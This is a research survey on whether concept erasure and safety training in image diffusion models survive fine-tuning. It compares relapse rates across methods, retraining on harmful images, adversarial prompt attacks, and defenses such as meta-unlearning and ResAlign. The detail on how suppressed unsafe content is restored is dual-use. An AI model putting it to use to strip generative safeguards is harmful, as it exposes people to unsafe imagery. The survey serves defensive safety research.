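In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) named the return of erased content "concept resurgence." They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four tasks: removing 100 celebrities, a film character, several kinds of object, and unsafe content. After each erasure, they fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen material from the same domain, excluding the erased concepts. For the celebrity task, they used pictures of other celebrities.

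The table shows two of the tasks. The celebrity columns give the share of images that a face classifier recognised as the erased person. The unsafe columns give the share of images generated from prompts about self-harm, hate, violence and harassment that the Q16 classifier labelled inappropriate. All figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after |
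|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 28% | 32% |
| SDD | 56% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 65% | 67% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 32% | 88% |
| Scissorhands | 8% | 89% | 40% | 85% |
| SalUn | 36% | 94% | 84% | 87% |

On celebrities, fine-tuning undid most of the suppression for five of the seven methods, while MACE lost a moderate amount and UCE almost nothing. However, the training data were close to the erased concept. Fine-tuning on a few more famous faces trains a model to draw famous faces in general, and SPQR's fine-tuning on everyday photographs does this much less. This may explain why EraseDiff does poorly here but fairly well in SPQR.

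UCE was stable under fine-tuning for different reasons in the two tasks. It removed celebrities almost completely and they stayed removed, but its results on unsafe content changed little because it had removed little in the first place. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose prompts labeled as having at least a 70 percent chance of producing an inappropriate image, and UCE still produced one 65 percent of the time. A robustness score alone would make UCE look like the best defense. SalUn, which produced inappropriate images 84 percent of the time before fine-tuning, had even less safety to lose.

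Erasing more concepts at once can make the suppression less stable. With ESD, the share of erased celebrities and objects that came back rose sharply with the number erased, though the other six methods showed no such trend. With MACE, erased concepts began to return after very short fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also bring back erased content when the prompt asks for something else. After the team erased cars and several other objects and then fine-tuned the model, a prompt for an airplane, an object the model was supposed to keep, could produce a car. ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD all had this fault in at least one of the object tests.

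Suriyakumar and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting resurgence. They study a simplified denoiser that multiplies the noisy image by a matrix W, and treat a concept as erased when W is zero along the directions that represent it. Their bounds imply that training on new data pushes W away from zero along those directions if the data overlaps with them, and that this has a larger effect where the new images vary little.

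The core of the argument fits in one direction. Let w be the denoiser's weight along an erased direction, and let s be the variance of the new images along it, with an average of zero. With α standing for αₜ at a given time step, the denoising loss is

w²(αs + 1 − α) − 2w√(1 − α) + 1

At w = 0 the slope is −2√(1 − α), so training always moves the weight away from zero. It settles at

w* = √(1 − α) / (αs + 1 − α)

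The proof shows that an erased weight does not stay at zero, which is weaker than showing that the concept returns. If the new images contain nothing along that direction (s = 0), then w* = 1/√(1 − α), and the denoiser treats everything there as noise and removes it. In this toy model, harmless data that lack the concept therefore train the model to leave it out. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that real denoisers are nonlinear, and their experiments are much better evidence than the proof.

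### What people saw

All the rates so far come from automated detectors. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) did not trust detectors to flag harmful images reliably, so they used human annotators in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* They randomly chose 50 prompts that I2P labels as unsafe, and the annotators marked each resulting image as safe, unsafe or undecidable. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.717, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

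After He and colleagues used UCE to remove unsafe concepts from FLUX, annotators judged 43 images safe. After fine-tuning, 12 of those 43 (28 percent) got a different label. With so few images, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 43 percent, and some labels may have changed because the annotators were unsure. Still, UCE on FLUX is among the most robust combinations in SPQR, with a score of 0.910, so a high robustness score may still allow many individual images to change category. The count of changed labels also doesn't measure the net effect, because fine-tuning may have made other images safe.

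The team also used UCE to balance the genders in pictures of people at work. They report that all four kinds of fine-tuning weakened this edit, by an average of 0.115 for three of them and 0.057 for DreamBooth, a method that teaches a model one subject from a few photographs. Each profession's figure comes from 30 images. Two samples of 30 from the same model would differ by about 0.10 on average by chance, unless they shared the same starting noise, so most of the reported loss could be sampling error. After every kind of fine-tuning, the edited model was still far closer to balance on average than the original model, which fits UCE's record in the other studies.

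He and colleagues also tested ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, and found that its edits survived less well than UCE's. UCE makes its changes in a single calculated step, while ESD, SDD and EraseDiff train the model gradually. Suriyakumar and colleagues noticed the same difference between the two kinds of method and suggest that a calculated edit, which maps a concept directly to a more general one, is harder to undo by accident. This explanation is still a guess, because the comparison includes only a few calculated methods and ReFACT was among the weaker ones.

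### Where preference training stands

The three other studies do not fill the gap in SPQR. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only erasure methods, He and colleagues tested model edits, and Kim and colleagues' main results concern ESD and SDD. A literature search found no test of a preference-trained image generator's safety after fine-tuning on harmless data, though one may exist.

DUO's preference training changes the weights through many small updates, as ESD and SDD do, and those two methods relapsed most clearly in the studies that report raw rates. UCE, the most stable method across studies, makes calculated edits to the cross-attention layers, which DUO does not change. DUO therefore looks more like the fragile methods than the stable one. But its training pairs teach the denoiser a safe alternative for each unsafe picture, and nobody has shown that the effect of this training fades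 at the same rate as ESD's.

Fine-tuning also changed the released version of FLUX.1 [dev], a commercial-grade model. After Kim and colleagues trained a small LoRA on Pokémon images, the share of generated pictures containing artists' signatures rose from 3 to 25 percent, although the Pokémon images had no signatures. They also show examples in which the fine-tuned model drew more nudity, but give no rate. They think fine-tuning brought back abilities that the developer had suppressed. The developer has not disclosed how it made the model safe, so we can't tell whether the suppression came from preference training or another method.

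Language models offer a closer parallel in method, since developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that a single pass of training on harmless datasets weakened the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. Safety weakened consistently more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other kinds. Preference training therefore does not always protect a model's safety from harmless fine-tuning, but these results do not establish how large the effect would be in a diffusion model, where the safety training acts on a denoiser and the output is an image.

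A direct test would need to measure the unsafe rates of the original and safety-trained models before and after identical fine-tuning, as Kim and colleagues did for ESD. It should use several sets of harmless images that vary in similarity to the suppressed content, and people should check a sample of the flagged images. DUO and AlignGuard would each add one row to an existing table. Because both are LoRAs, the experiment could also test whether detaching them during fine-tuning protects them as it protected SDD.

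## Does it survive deliberate retraining, and can models be built to resist it?

Nobody appears to have published a test of deliberate retraining on DUO, AlignGuard or any other preference-trained image generator. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites DUO as related work but does not test it. Most of the evidence on deliberate retraining comes from researchers who build defenses against it, because they also have to test undefended models. The four teams discussed below ran their main experiments on concept erasure.

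SafeGen is the method most similar to DUO in these experiments. It also learns from pictures and leaves the cross-attention layers alone, but it trains the denoiser's other attention layers to turn unsafe images into a blur. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned SafeGen for 200 steps on two sets of harmless images. The share of unsafe images on I2P's sexual prompts rose from 12 percent to 32 percent with one set and 33 percent with the other, close to the 36 percent of untreated Stable Diffusion 1.4. Learning from pictures instead of words therefore did not protect SafeGen even from harmless training. DUO may do better because it trains towards a realistic safe picture and uses a preference loss, but the SafeGen result is a good reason to test it.

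### How far undefended models relapse

Gao and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with SDD, UCE, RECE and three settings of ESD. They then retrained the six resulting models on harmful images for up to 300 steps and measured how often each generated nudity on I2P's nudity prompts. The untreated model did so 97 percent of the time. The published rates are all multiples of 1/142, so each probably comes from 142 images, and one image changes a rate by 0.7 percentage points.

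Before retraining, the six erased models drew nudity 7 percent of the time on average. Retraining on a varied set of harmful images raised the average to 27 percent after 50 steps and 40 percent after 100, where it roughly stayed. After 300 steps, the average reached 47 percent with a narrower set of harmful images but only 15 percent with harmless images. Among the erasure methods, RECE never went above 23 percent, while SDD, UCE and the version of ESD that edits every denoiser weight all passed 55 percent at some point.

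None of the models got back to 97 percent. Either they had lost part of the ability, or 300 steps on these images is a mild test. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which as few as 20 steps on harmful images largely restored a model's unsafe output, which favours the second explanation. They also found that when at least a fifth of the fine-tuning images were unsafe, most of the erased models they tested came close to the untreated model's rate.

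George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, tested a case between harmless fine-tuning and deliberate retraining. They retrained erased models on 50 images of each of ten subjects related to the erased one, and took steps to keep the erased subject out of the images. A classifier then found nudity in 73 percent of images from a model erased with ESD, up from 24 percent before the retraining. The rate rose from 16 to 70 percent for MACE and from 0 to 61 percent for Receler, which adds small trained modules to the denoiser. The original model's rate was 95 percent.

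Yet the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* lists no revival for MACE or Receler. George and colleagues count a concept as revived only when the classifier recognises it in at least 30 percent of images and the CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the original model's. Both models easily passed the first threshold but missed the second. An image can match its prompt poorly and still show nudity, so the rule makes more sense for golf balls and painting styles, the study's main subjects, than for safety.

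### Rehearsing the retraining before release

Gao and colleagues' defense, meta-unlearning, prepares a model for training that will happen after its release. It adds a loop to an ordinary erasure method:

1. The software copies the current model and trains the copy briefly on harmful images, as a retrainer would.
2. It scores the copy with a meta objective, which is low when the copy has learned little about the harmful images and has lost some related harmless knowledge.
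3. It adjusts the weights of the model that the developer will release, in the direction that would have lowered the copy's score, and starts again.

The meta objective is

L_meta = −L(θ_FT; harmful) − ζ · [L(θ_FT; retained) − L(θ; retained)]

Here θ is the weights to be released, θ_FT is the copy's weights after the rehearsal, L is the denoising loss on the named images, and ζ is a constant. The first term rewards a high error on harmful images after retraining. The square bracket measures how much retraining damages the concepts the model should keep, and the minus sign in front rewards that damage. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. In their example, a model needs the concept of skin to relearn nudity, so retraining on nudity should ruin its ability to draw skin.

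For a single small rehearsal step of size τ, the objective is approximately

L_meta ≈ −L(θ; harmful) + τ‖g_h‖² + τζ · (g_h · g_r)

where g_h and g_r are the gradients of the loss on harmful and on retained images. Minimising the second term makes g_h small, so the first steps of retraining barely move the weights. Minimising the third pushes the two gradients more than 90 degrees apart, so that a step which helps with harmful images hurts the retained ones. Both terms describe the model at θ. Once retraining has moved the weights some distance away, the gradients can be quite different, and the approximation gives no assurance about them.

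The table averages Gao and colleagues' nudity rates over the six erased models, with and without the defense.

| Retraining steps | Varied harmful set, undefended | Varied, defended | Narrow harmful set, undefended | Narrow, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6% | 0.9% | 6.6% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 27.3% | 11.0% | 29.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 39.7% | 23.7% | 34.0% | 17.5% |
| 200 | 41.7% | 29.5% | 38.0% | 23.6% |
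| 300 | 39.6% | 28.9% | 47.2% | 32.3% |

Meta-unlearning lowered the average nudity rate at every stage, but its advantage shrank as fine-tuning continued. On the varied set, defended models produced 60 percent less nudity than undefended ones after 50 steps, but only 27 percent less after 300. For some methods, the defense made little difference by then. SDD's rate, for example, was 54 percent without it and 49 percent with it, a difference of eight images.

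The defense did little harm to ordinary images. FID rose by 0.7 to 1.6 for four of the six models and fell for the other two, and CLIP scores hardly changed. Gao and colleagues also show sample pictures in which a defended model still works normally after 100 steps of harmless training, but they give no scores for this.

The evidence for self-destruction is weaker. Gao and colleagues retrained one defended model on harmful images and tracked its pictures for the word "woman" over the first 12 steps. After one step the picture had no human features. Over the following steps the model got better at drawing women again, though the pictures stayed poor. If the model recovers that fast, the damage probably explains little of the protection that remains at 200 or 300 steps.

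Gao and colleagues tested meta-unlearning with images from a different generator than the one that supplied its rehearsal images. They also tried harmless images, after which the defended models averaged 5 percent nudity. Meta-unlearning offers almost no help against adversarial prompts, since the prompt search UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 65 percent of the time against RECE alone and 63 percent against RECE with meta-unlearning, a difference of three prompts if the test again used 142.

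### Rehearsing many kinds of fine-tuning

Li and colleagues' method, ResAlign, also rehearses later training, but it varies the rehearsal. Its objective is

H(θ) + a · R(θ) + b · [H(θ_FT) − H(θ)]

H(θ) is the negative of the denoising error on harmful images, so it falls as the model gets worse at denoising them. R(θ) measures how far the model's noise predictions on harmless prompts have drifted from the original model's. The bracketed term is the relapse, or how much harmful ability a round of fine-tuning restores. The constants a and b weight the terms of the objective.

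To reduce the relapse, the software must know how a change in the starting weights θ would alter the fine-tuned weights θ_FT. An exact answer requires tracking every step of the fine-tuning, which takes too much memory. Li and colleagues instead assume that fine-tuning settles at the point that best balances a low training loss against staying close to where it started:

θ_FT = the θ′ that minimises L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / (2γ)

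The answer then depends only on the endpoint. With a single weight, if g is the slope of H at the fine-tuned weight and h is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss there, the slope with respect to the starting weight is

x = g / (1 + γh)

Where the fine-tuning loss curves steeply, fine-tuning reaches about the same weight wherever it starts, so the developer has little influence. Where the loss is flat, fine-tuning leaves the starting weight largely intact, along with any protection built into it.

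For each update, ResAlign runs several rehearsals of fine-tuning. It randomly chooses the images for each one, some of them harmful, along with the length (5 to 30 steps), optimiser and other conditions. Most of the benefit came from this variety. After fine-tuning on harmless images, a version trained without rehearsal produced unsafe images 22.7 percent of the time. Adding one fixed kind of rehearsal reduced this to 18.3 percent, varying the images reduced it to 3.2 percent, and varying the other conditions as well reduced it to 1.9 percent.

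Li and colleagues' main comparison uses two sets of harmless images, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. The table gives the share of unsafe images generated from I2P's sexual prompts before and after 200 steps of training. LCFDSD is an earlier defense against harmful retraining and has two versions.

| Model | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
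| Untreated Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 36.0% | not given | not given | 16.9 |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.3 |
| LCFDSD, noise guidance | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 47.2 |
| LCFDSD, latent transformation | 18.3% | 24.7% | 28.3% | 31.7 |
| Meta-unlearning | not given | 11.3% | 15.2% | not given |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.2 |

ResAlign held up far better than the others and reduced image quality about as much as AdvUnlearn did. Its unsafe rate also stayed low when Li and colleagues extended the harmless fine-tuning to 500 steps, many times longer than any fine-tuning simulated during ResAlign's training. They also applied ResAlign to Stable Diffusion 2.0, SDXL and two popular community models, whose unsafe rates were between 3 and 9 percent after LoRA training on the same harmless datasets.

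ResAlign regained more unsafe behavior after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, even though its training had simulated fine-tuning on other images from the same collection. DiffusionDB contains real users' prompts and pictures, some of which may be close to what the model should not draw. Fine-tuning on Kim and colleagues' borderline drawings had a similar effect on ESD and SDD.

The developers' own explanation of why ResAlign works suggests that it should be weaker against deliberate retraining. They treat fine-tuning as a small random shift ξ in the weights and expand the harmfulness loss around θ:

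H(θ + ξ) ≈ H(θ) + ∇H · ξ + ½ ξᵀ(∇²H)ξ

If ξ is random, the middle term averages to zero, and the expected relapse depends only on the curvature ∇²H. ResAlign favours weights where that curvature is low, so a random shift changes little. But each step of training on harmful images moves the weights in the direction that raises H, so the middle term adds up. Li and colleagues warn that the analysis may fail when the shift is large or badly behaved.

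When Li and colleagues retrained a model protected by ResAlign on sexually explicit images, using an objective designed to escape that protection, its unsafe rate rose from 0.1 percent to 24 percent in both variants they tried. That closes about two-thirds of the gap between the safe model and the untreated one. They say the special objective gained little over ordinary retraining, for which they give results on harmful images only as a chart. In the chart, ResAlign's unsafe rate stays below that of the other methods at every proportion of harmful images, so it helps, but the model still lost most of its safety when retrained with the special objective.

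ResAlign resists adversarial prompts better than meta-unlearning does, although it was not designed to resist them. SneakyPrompt succeeded on 0.5 percent of prompts against ResAlign, compared with 13.8 percent against ESD. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 34 percent against ResAlign, compared with 83 percent against ESD. Combining ResAlign with AdvUnlearn, which trains on adversarial prompts, cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to 8.5 percent.

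A developer could in principle use preference training within this framework. The term H(θ) resembles the half of the DPO loss that raises the error on the rejected image, but it lacks the other half, which gives the model a preferred image to draw instead. Perhaps for that reason, ResAlign produces distorted, mosaic-like pictures for harmful prompts and sometimes for related ones. Li and colleagues showed that other losses can be used in the framework, but they did not try a preference loss. With ESD's loss, the unsafe rate rose from 6.1 percent to 8.2 percent after LoRA training on one harmless set and to 11.8 percent on the other. ESD alone relapsed much more in the table, though the table used full fine-tuning.

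### Making harmful content hard to learn

Retraining may work even if the model retains no knowledge of the suppressed content. Diffusion models can learn a new subject from a handful of pictures, and Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can teach the suppressed content the same way. A second family of defenses, called immunization, therefore tries to make the model bad at learning harmful content in particular.

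IMMA, an early method of this kind, was first designed to protect against people who personalise a model without permission, for instance on someone else's work. A simulated user trains the model on the protected concept to reduce its error as far as possible. The developer then changes the starting weights so that this training ends with a high error, and repeats the process until the training makes little progress. Li and colleagues adapted IMMA to unsafe content and found unsafe rates of 7.5 and 13.2 percent after the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, lower than for meta-unlearning but higher than for ResAlign. That comparison does not include fine-tuning on harmful images, which immunization is meant to resist.

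Li and colleagues attribute ResAlign's advantage over both rivals partly to the rivals' simpler mathematics, which they say ignores how the starting weights affect the result of fine-tuning. This is doubtful for meta-unlearning, since Gao and colleagues say they compute gradients through the rehearsal step. The experiment that removed the variety from ResAlign's rehearsal conditions better supports Li and colleagues' other explanation, that the rivals rehearse under fixed conditions.

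An immunized model must still be able to learn harmless things, or nobody will want to build on it. This is difficult because the same weights serve both purposes, so a model that cannot learn naked bodies may also struggle with a portrait or a life-drawing style. LCFDSD, which tries to make harmful images harder to learn by pushing the model's internal representations of clean and harmful images apart, is an example of this going badly. Li and colleagues tested two versions, which had FID scores of 47 and 32 (lower is better), compared with 17 for ESD, the model they started from. Both versions also drew more unsafe images than ESD did after harmless fine-tuning. However, Li and colleagues are a rival team, and their tests did not measure what LCFDSD does best.

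*GIFT* (2025) makes retaining safe concepts an explicit goal, alongside resisting malicious fine-tuning. Li and colleagues are again the best source of numbers on that side of the problem. They personalised both the untreated model and the ResAlign model in four ways and measured success with the DINO score, which uses an image-recognition network to assess how similar generated pictures are to reference pictures.

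| Harmless subject | DINO score, untreated | DINO score, ResAlign | Unsafe images, untreated | Unsafe images, ResAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular dog | 0.876 | 0.861 | 36.5% | 0.2% |
| Art styles | 0.161 | 0.179 | 34.2% | 0.1% |
| Pokémon | 0.455 | 0.433 | 32.7% | 0.3% |
| Faces | 0.567 | 0.551 | 32.4% | 0.5% |

ResAlign slightly reduced likeness in three cases and improved it in the fourth, and the model stayed safe in all of them. Two of the four personalisation methods had not been simulated during ResAlign's training. Faces are the most demanding subject because they share the most with the suppressed content, but they lost no more likeness than Pokémon did. A model can evidently resist relapse and remain useful for ordinary purposes when the later training is harmless.

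### Constraining or replacing what was removed

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from a model that already has a concept erased and give it a short extra round of training, which they call hardening. The method, PGU, works as follows:

1. The developer picks harmless "retain" concepts that look like the erased one. For a golf ball these include a ping-pong ball, a pearl and an egg.
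2. The software runs them through the denoiser and records the inputs r that reach each layer. It adds up the products rᵀr into a matrix and finds the few directions that account for most of the variation, M.
3. It trains the model for 100 more steps. Before each step it removes from the gradient g everything that lies along those directions:

g′ = g − gP, where P = MMᵀ

The resulting weight change has no component along the recorded directions, so the layer's output stays the same for any input that lies within them. The extra training can therefore strengthen the erasure without affecting the lookalikes.

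Aladawi and colleagues go further and say that the projection guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but the mathematics does not support this. The projection constrains only the developer's 100 steps. Someone who later downloads the model trains it with ordinary gradients, which can point along any direction, including the ones the projection protected. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether hardening slows a relapse.

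They tested it with the same kind of harmless, related images that George and colleagues used, in ten stages ending at 500 images. They applied the same double threshold for revival and also ran meta-unlearning on the same erased model. The table gives the stage at which the concept revived and the highest share of images in which a classifier recognised it.

| Erased concept | ESD alone | ESD with PGU | ESD with meta-unlearning |
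|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Stage 6, 71.4% | No revival, 28.6% | Stage 7, 35.2% |
| Golf ball | Stage 1, 75.0% | Stage 4, 40.0% | No revival, 22.5% |

A good deal of the Van Gogh style came back under PGU, though Aladawi and colleagues describe the result as complete protection. The rate rose from about 5 percent before fine-tuning to a peak of 28.6 percent, just under the 30 percent threshold. The researchers attribute the difference between the two defenses to how the denoiser stores concepts. In their account, a style is spread over many layers, which suits a projection because it covers many directions at once, while an object sits in fewer places, which a rehearsal can anticipate. This explanation is a guess, since it rests on one style and one object.

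In a version of ESD that edits only the cross-attention layers, the golf ball returned at stage 4 with or without PGU. PGU also could not help a model from which UCE had failed to remove the golf ball. The main results include no run with the same 100 extra steps but no projection, so some of the benefit may come from the additional erasure training. However, weaker projection gave less protection in most comparisons, which suggests that the projection contributes.

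PGU takes about six minutes, compared with about two hours for meta-unlearning. Aladawi and colleagues did not test PGU on nudity or harmful images, and they report no FID or similar score, so its effect on ordinary images is unknown.

Another approach is to teach the model a specific alternative to the removed content. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes one such method, DiMUM. The approach has some appeal because the model would have to lose the alternative before the old content could return. DUO's training pairs use the same idea.

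The erasure results above show that training a model to replace an unwanted concept with something else does not guarantee durability. SDD replaces the concept with whatever the model draws for an empty prompt, and 300 steps of harmful retraining raised its nudity rate from 1 to 54 percent. The choice of replacement may matter, though. When George and colleagues used UCE to map "golf ball" to "outdoor activity", the classifier found golf balls in 1 percent of images before fine-tuning and 11 percent after all ten stages. Aladawi and colleagues' UCE model still drew golf balls 80 percent of the time before any fine-tuning, which they suspect was due to its settings and the format of its text inputs. A realistic safe picture, as used in DUO, is a much more specific target than an empty prompt, but no experiment has compared the two under deliberate retraining.

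### How much longer does retraining take?

A defense might hold however long the retraining runs, or it might only make the relapse slower. To tell these apart, it helps to compare how many steps each model needs to reach the same unsafe rate u:

D(u) = steps for the defended model / steps for the undefended model

Gao and colleagues' averages give a rough estimate of D. On the narrow set, undefended models produced nudity 29.5 percent of the time after 50 steps. Defended models reached that rate after about 270 steps, interpolating between the measurements at 200 and 300, so D is a little over 5. On the varied set, models reached a rate of 27.3 percent after 50 steps without the defense and about 160 with it, so D is a little over 3. The defended models' nudity rate was still rising at the last measurement on the narrow set. On the varied set, both groups levelled off, the defended one about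 11 percentage points lower, which may be a real ceiling or a limit of those particular training images.

The comparable figure for PGU is 4 stages of retraining on harmless images, for the golf ball. ResAlign has no such figure for harmful images because the published rates cover only one length of retraining. With harmless images, it held for the longest retraining tested.

Raising the number of retraining steps from 50 to between 150 and 250 is a small obstacle for someone who wants the content back. It matters more for people who would bring the content back by accident through harmless fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues argue is far more common. They also consider perfect resistance to harmful data very difficult and perhaps impossible, since someone can always teach the model the content from scratch. If so, a defense could at most make suppressed content as slow to learn as it would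 be for a model that had never seen it. None of these teams measured how many steps such a model needs, so it is unclear how much defenses could still improve.

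## Why does trained-in safety come undone?

Researchers explain these failures in several ways. Preference training may only make unsafe images rarer, so that some inputs or random seeds still produce them. Safety training may break the link between certain words and images without removing the model's knowledge of those images. Or the change to the weights may be small and easy for later training to overwrite. All three can be true of the same model, but they predict different failures, and published results distinguish them in some cases.

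### Unsafe images become rarer, not impossible

The ideal solution of preference training multiplies the original probability of each image by e^(r(x)/β) and rescales the result. For an unsafe image u and a safe image s, it gives

p\*(u) / p\*(s) = [p_ref(u) / p_ref(s)] · e^(−(r(s) − r(u))/β)

If the two rewards differ by 10β, the last factor is e⁻¹⁰, about 0.00005. A model that was equally likely to draw either image would now draw the unsafe one about once for every 22,000 times it drew the safe one. A larger gap makes the factor smaller, but no finite gap makes it zero.

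Proving that unsafe images stay reachable is a weak result, because the random noise in a diffusion model gives nearly every possible image some tiny probability, even if the model never saw an unsafe picture. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that an erased concept keeps a positive probability when the sampler adds randomness, but they don't establish how large that probability is.

The formula has a more informative consequence for two unsafe images with the same reward. Their factors cancel, so

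p\*(u₁) / p\*(u₂) = p_ref(u₁) / p_ref(u₂)

The ideal solution therefore preserves everything the original model knew about which unsafe pictures are likely and which are not. Suppose that all safe images share one reward and all unsafe images share a lower one, with a gap of g·β. For a given prompt, training then changes a single number, the share w of unsafe images:

w\* = w·e^(−g) / (1 − w + w·e^(−g))

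With w = 0.5 and g = 10, the share falls to 0.00005. Later training would only have to raise that share again, not teach the model what bodies or wounds look like. This makes fast relearning plausible but doesn't prove it, because training changes the network's weights rather than w directly, and the formula doesn't show how many steps it takes to move w back.

Real training doesn't necessarily reach the ideal either. The formula also preserves the relative odds of harmless images that have equal rewards, so training should preserve ordinary pictures. Park and colleagues found that it did not, which is why DUO needs its output-preserving term. The corrupted pictures that DUO models drew from learned embeddings also suggest that training falls short of the ideal. Reweighting can make an image much more likely only if that image has a high reward, and there is no reason a corrupted picture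 would have one. A learned embedding is an unusual input, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it points to damage beyond a change in the odds.

Putting DUO's β of 500 into the formula also wouldn't show how rare nudity became, because that β is on a different scale. The full derivation multiplies β by the number of time steps and by a weight that depends on the noise level, but the loss that Park and colleagues train with drops both. They report how often attacks succeed, but not how far the probability of an unsafe image fell.

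### Blocked knowledge and removed knowledge

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when prompted for it but can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, training lowers the probability of the concept itself, whatever the input. Testing with an ordinary prompt can't distinguish the two, because a model that has lost a concept draws some other coherent picture, and so does an untouched model given a meaningless string of letters.

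Besides the learned embeddings discussed earlier, they tested the erased model by having it finish a picture that the original model had started. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps for the erased concept, and the erased model runs the rest. In a separate test, the erased model makes the whole picture, but the sampler adds extra noise after every step, which lets the image move further from its usual path. They ran this version several times and kept the image closest to the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. The rate for the original model alone was 78 percent.

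| Erasure method | Takes over after 5 steps | Takes over after 10 steps | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task vectors | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

UCE and ESD-x, which edit only the layers that process the prompt, finish the forbidden picture about 40 percent of the time when they take over after the original model has run 5 steps, and more than half the time after 10. They evidently kept much of the knowledge needed to draw it. STEREO's result is more surprising. Learned embeddings had succeeded against it only 6 percent of the time, yet it finished a fifth of the pictures when it took over after 10 steps.

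An unfinished picture already contains a rough layout, so some of the recovery could come from the picture rather than the model. The bottom two rows suggest this effect is limited, since models treated with gradient ascent or task vectors started from the same unfinished pictures and seldom completed them. But those methods also damaged unrelated concepts, so the models may have failed because they were weaker overall. Lu and colleagues tested ten kinds of object and three art styles, and left abstract concepts such as violence for later work.

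Safety methods that retrain only the text encoder are the clearest case of knowledge being blocked rather than removed. SAGE, Yousaf and colleagues' method, cut the average attack success rate to 1.2 percent without changing the denoiser, so a low attack success rate is possible even when the denoiser has lost no knowledge. Something similar happens in image classifiers. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (not the similarly titled paper by George and colleagues) attributes much of the apparent success of unlearning in classifiers to a mismatch between the network's internal features and its last layer, which turns those features into a label.

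DUO was designed to avoid this. It trains on pictures and leaves the prompt-reading layers alone, and at its stronger settings it mostly produces broken images when given learned embeddings. It therefore looks closer to removal than UCE does. Its lighter settings look more like avoidance, because they blocked far fewer of the existing adversarial prompts. Running the unfinished-picture test on DUO would help distinguish removal from avoidance.

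Lu and colleagues found that replacing a deterministic sampler with a standard random one raised the rate at which the erased concept appeared from near zero to between 13 and 20 percent for three erasure methods. SafeDiffusion-R1, another preference-trained model, kept its nudity scores near zero with all nine samplers its developers tried. The two studies tested different content and scored images differently, so this is only limited evidence that SafeDiffusion-R1 lacks a comparable weakness.

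### Does later training overwrite the change?

The overwriting account holds that safety training usually makes a modest change to a finished model's weights, and that later training may reverse this change by moving the same weights. If so, the weights of a model that becomes unsafe again should move back along the path that safety training took, rather than in random directions.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tested this in small networks that evaluate logical formulas, where researchers can locate each piece of knowledge in the weights. The researchers erased one clause of a formula and then fine-tuned the network on unrelated clauses. In many cases, erasure had left the weights close to their old values. During fine-tuning, the weights moved parallel to the direction of the erasure, which random drift would not explain. This agrees with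 Kim and colleagues' finding that a style adapter had partly learned the opposite of the safety adapter. But logic networks are very different from Stable Diffusion, and comparable measurements of weight movement in preference-trained image generators are hard to find.

A second measurement compares relearning speed with that of a model that never had the concept. *UNO* (2025) did this for small diffusion models by training a control from scratch without one class of images. The researchers then gave the unlearned models and the control the same 20 images of the missing class and 50 training steps:

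| Training data | Which models drew the missing class more often after retraining? |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | The control; every unlearned model regained less |
| CelebA (faces) | The unlearned models; every one regained more than the control |

The unlearned models must have kept something that sped up relearning on faces, but on digits, unlearning left them worse at learning the class than if they had never seen it. So relapse does not always mean that hidden knowledge has returned, and results on simple images are a poor guide to results on complex ones. The experiment was run only once, and *UNO* omits the comparison on the much larger ImageNet collection because training a control would have taken too much compute.

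Where the change is made also seems to matter. Aladawi and colleagues compared two versions of ESD on harmless, related training images. The table shows their results beside Lu and colleagues' learned-embedding rates.

| Method | Layers changed | Concept recovered by learned embedding | Van Gogh style after fine-tuning | Golf ball after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Outside cross-attention | 31.8% | Revived at stage 6 | Revived at stage 1 |
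| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 65.9% | No revival, peak 19% | Revived at stage 4 |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 71.2% | No revival, peak 24% | Never removed |

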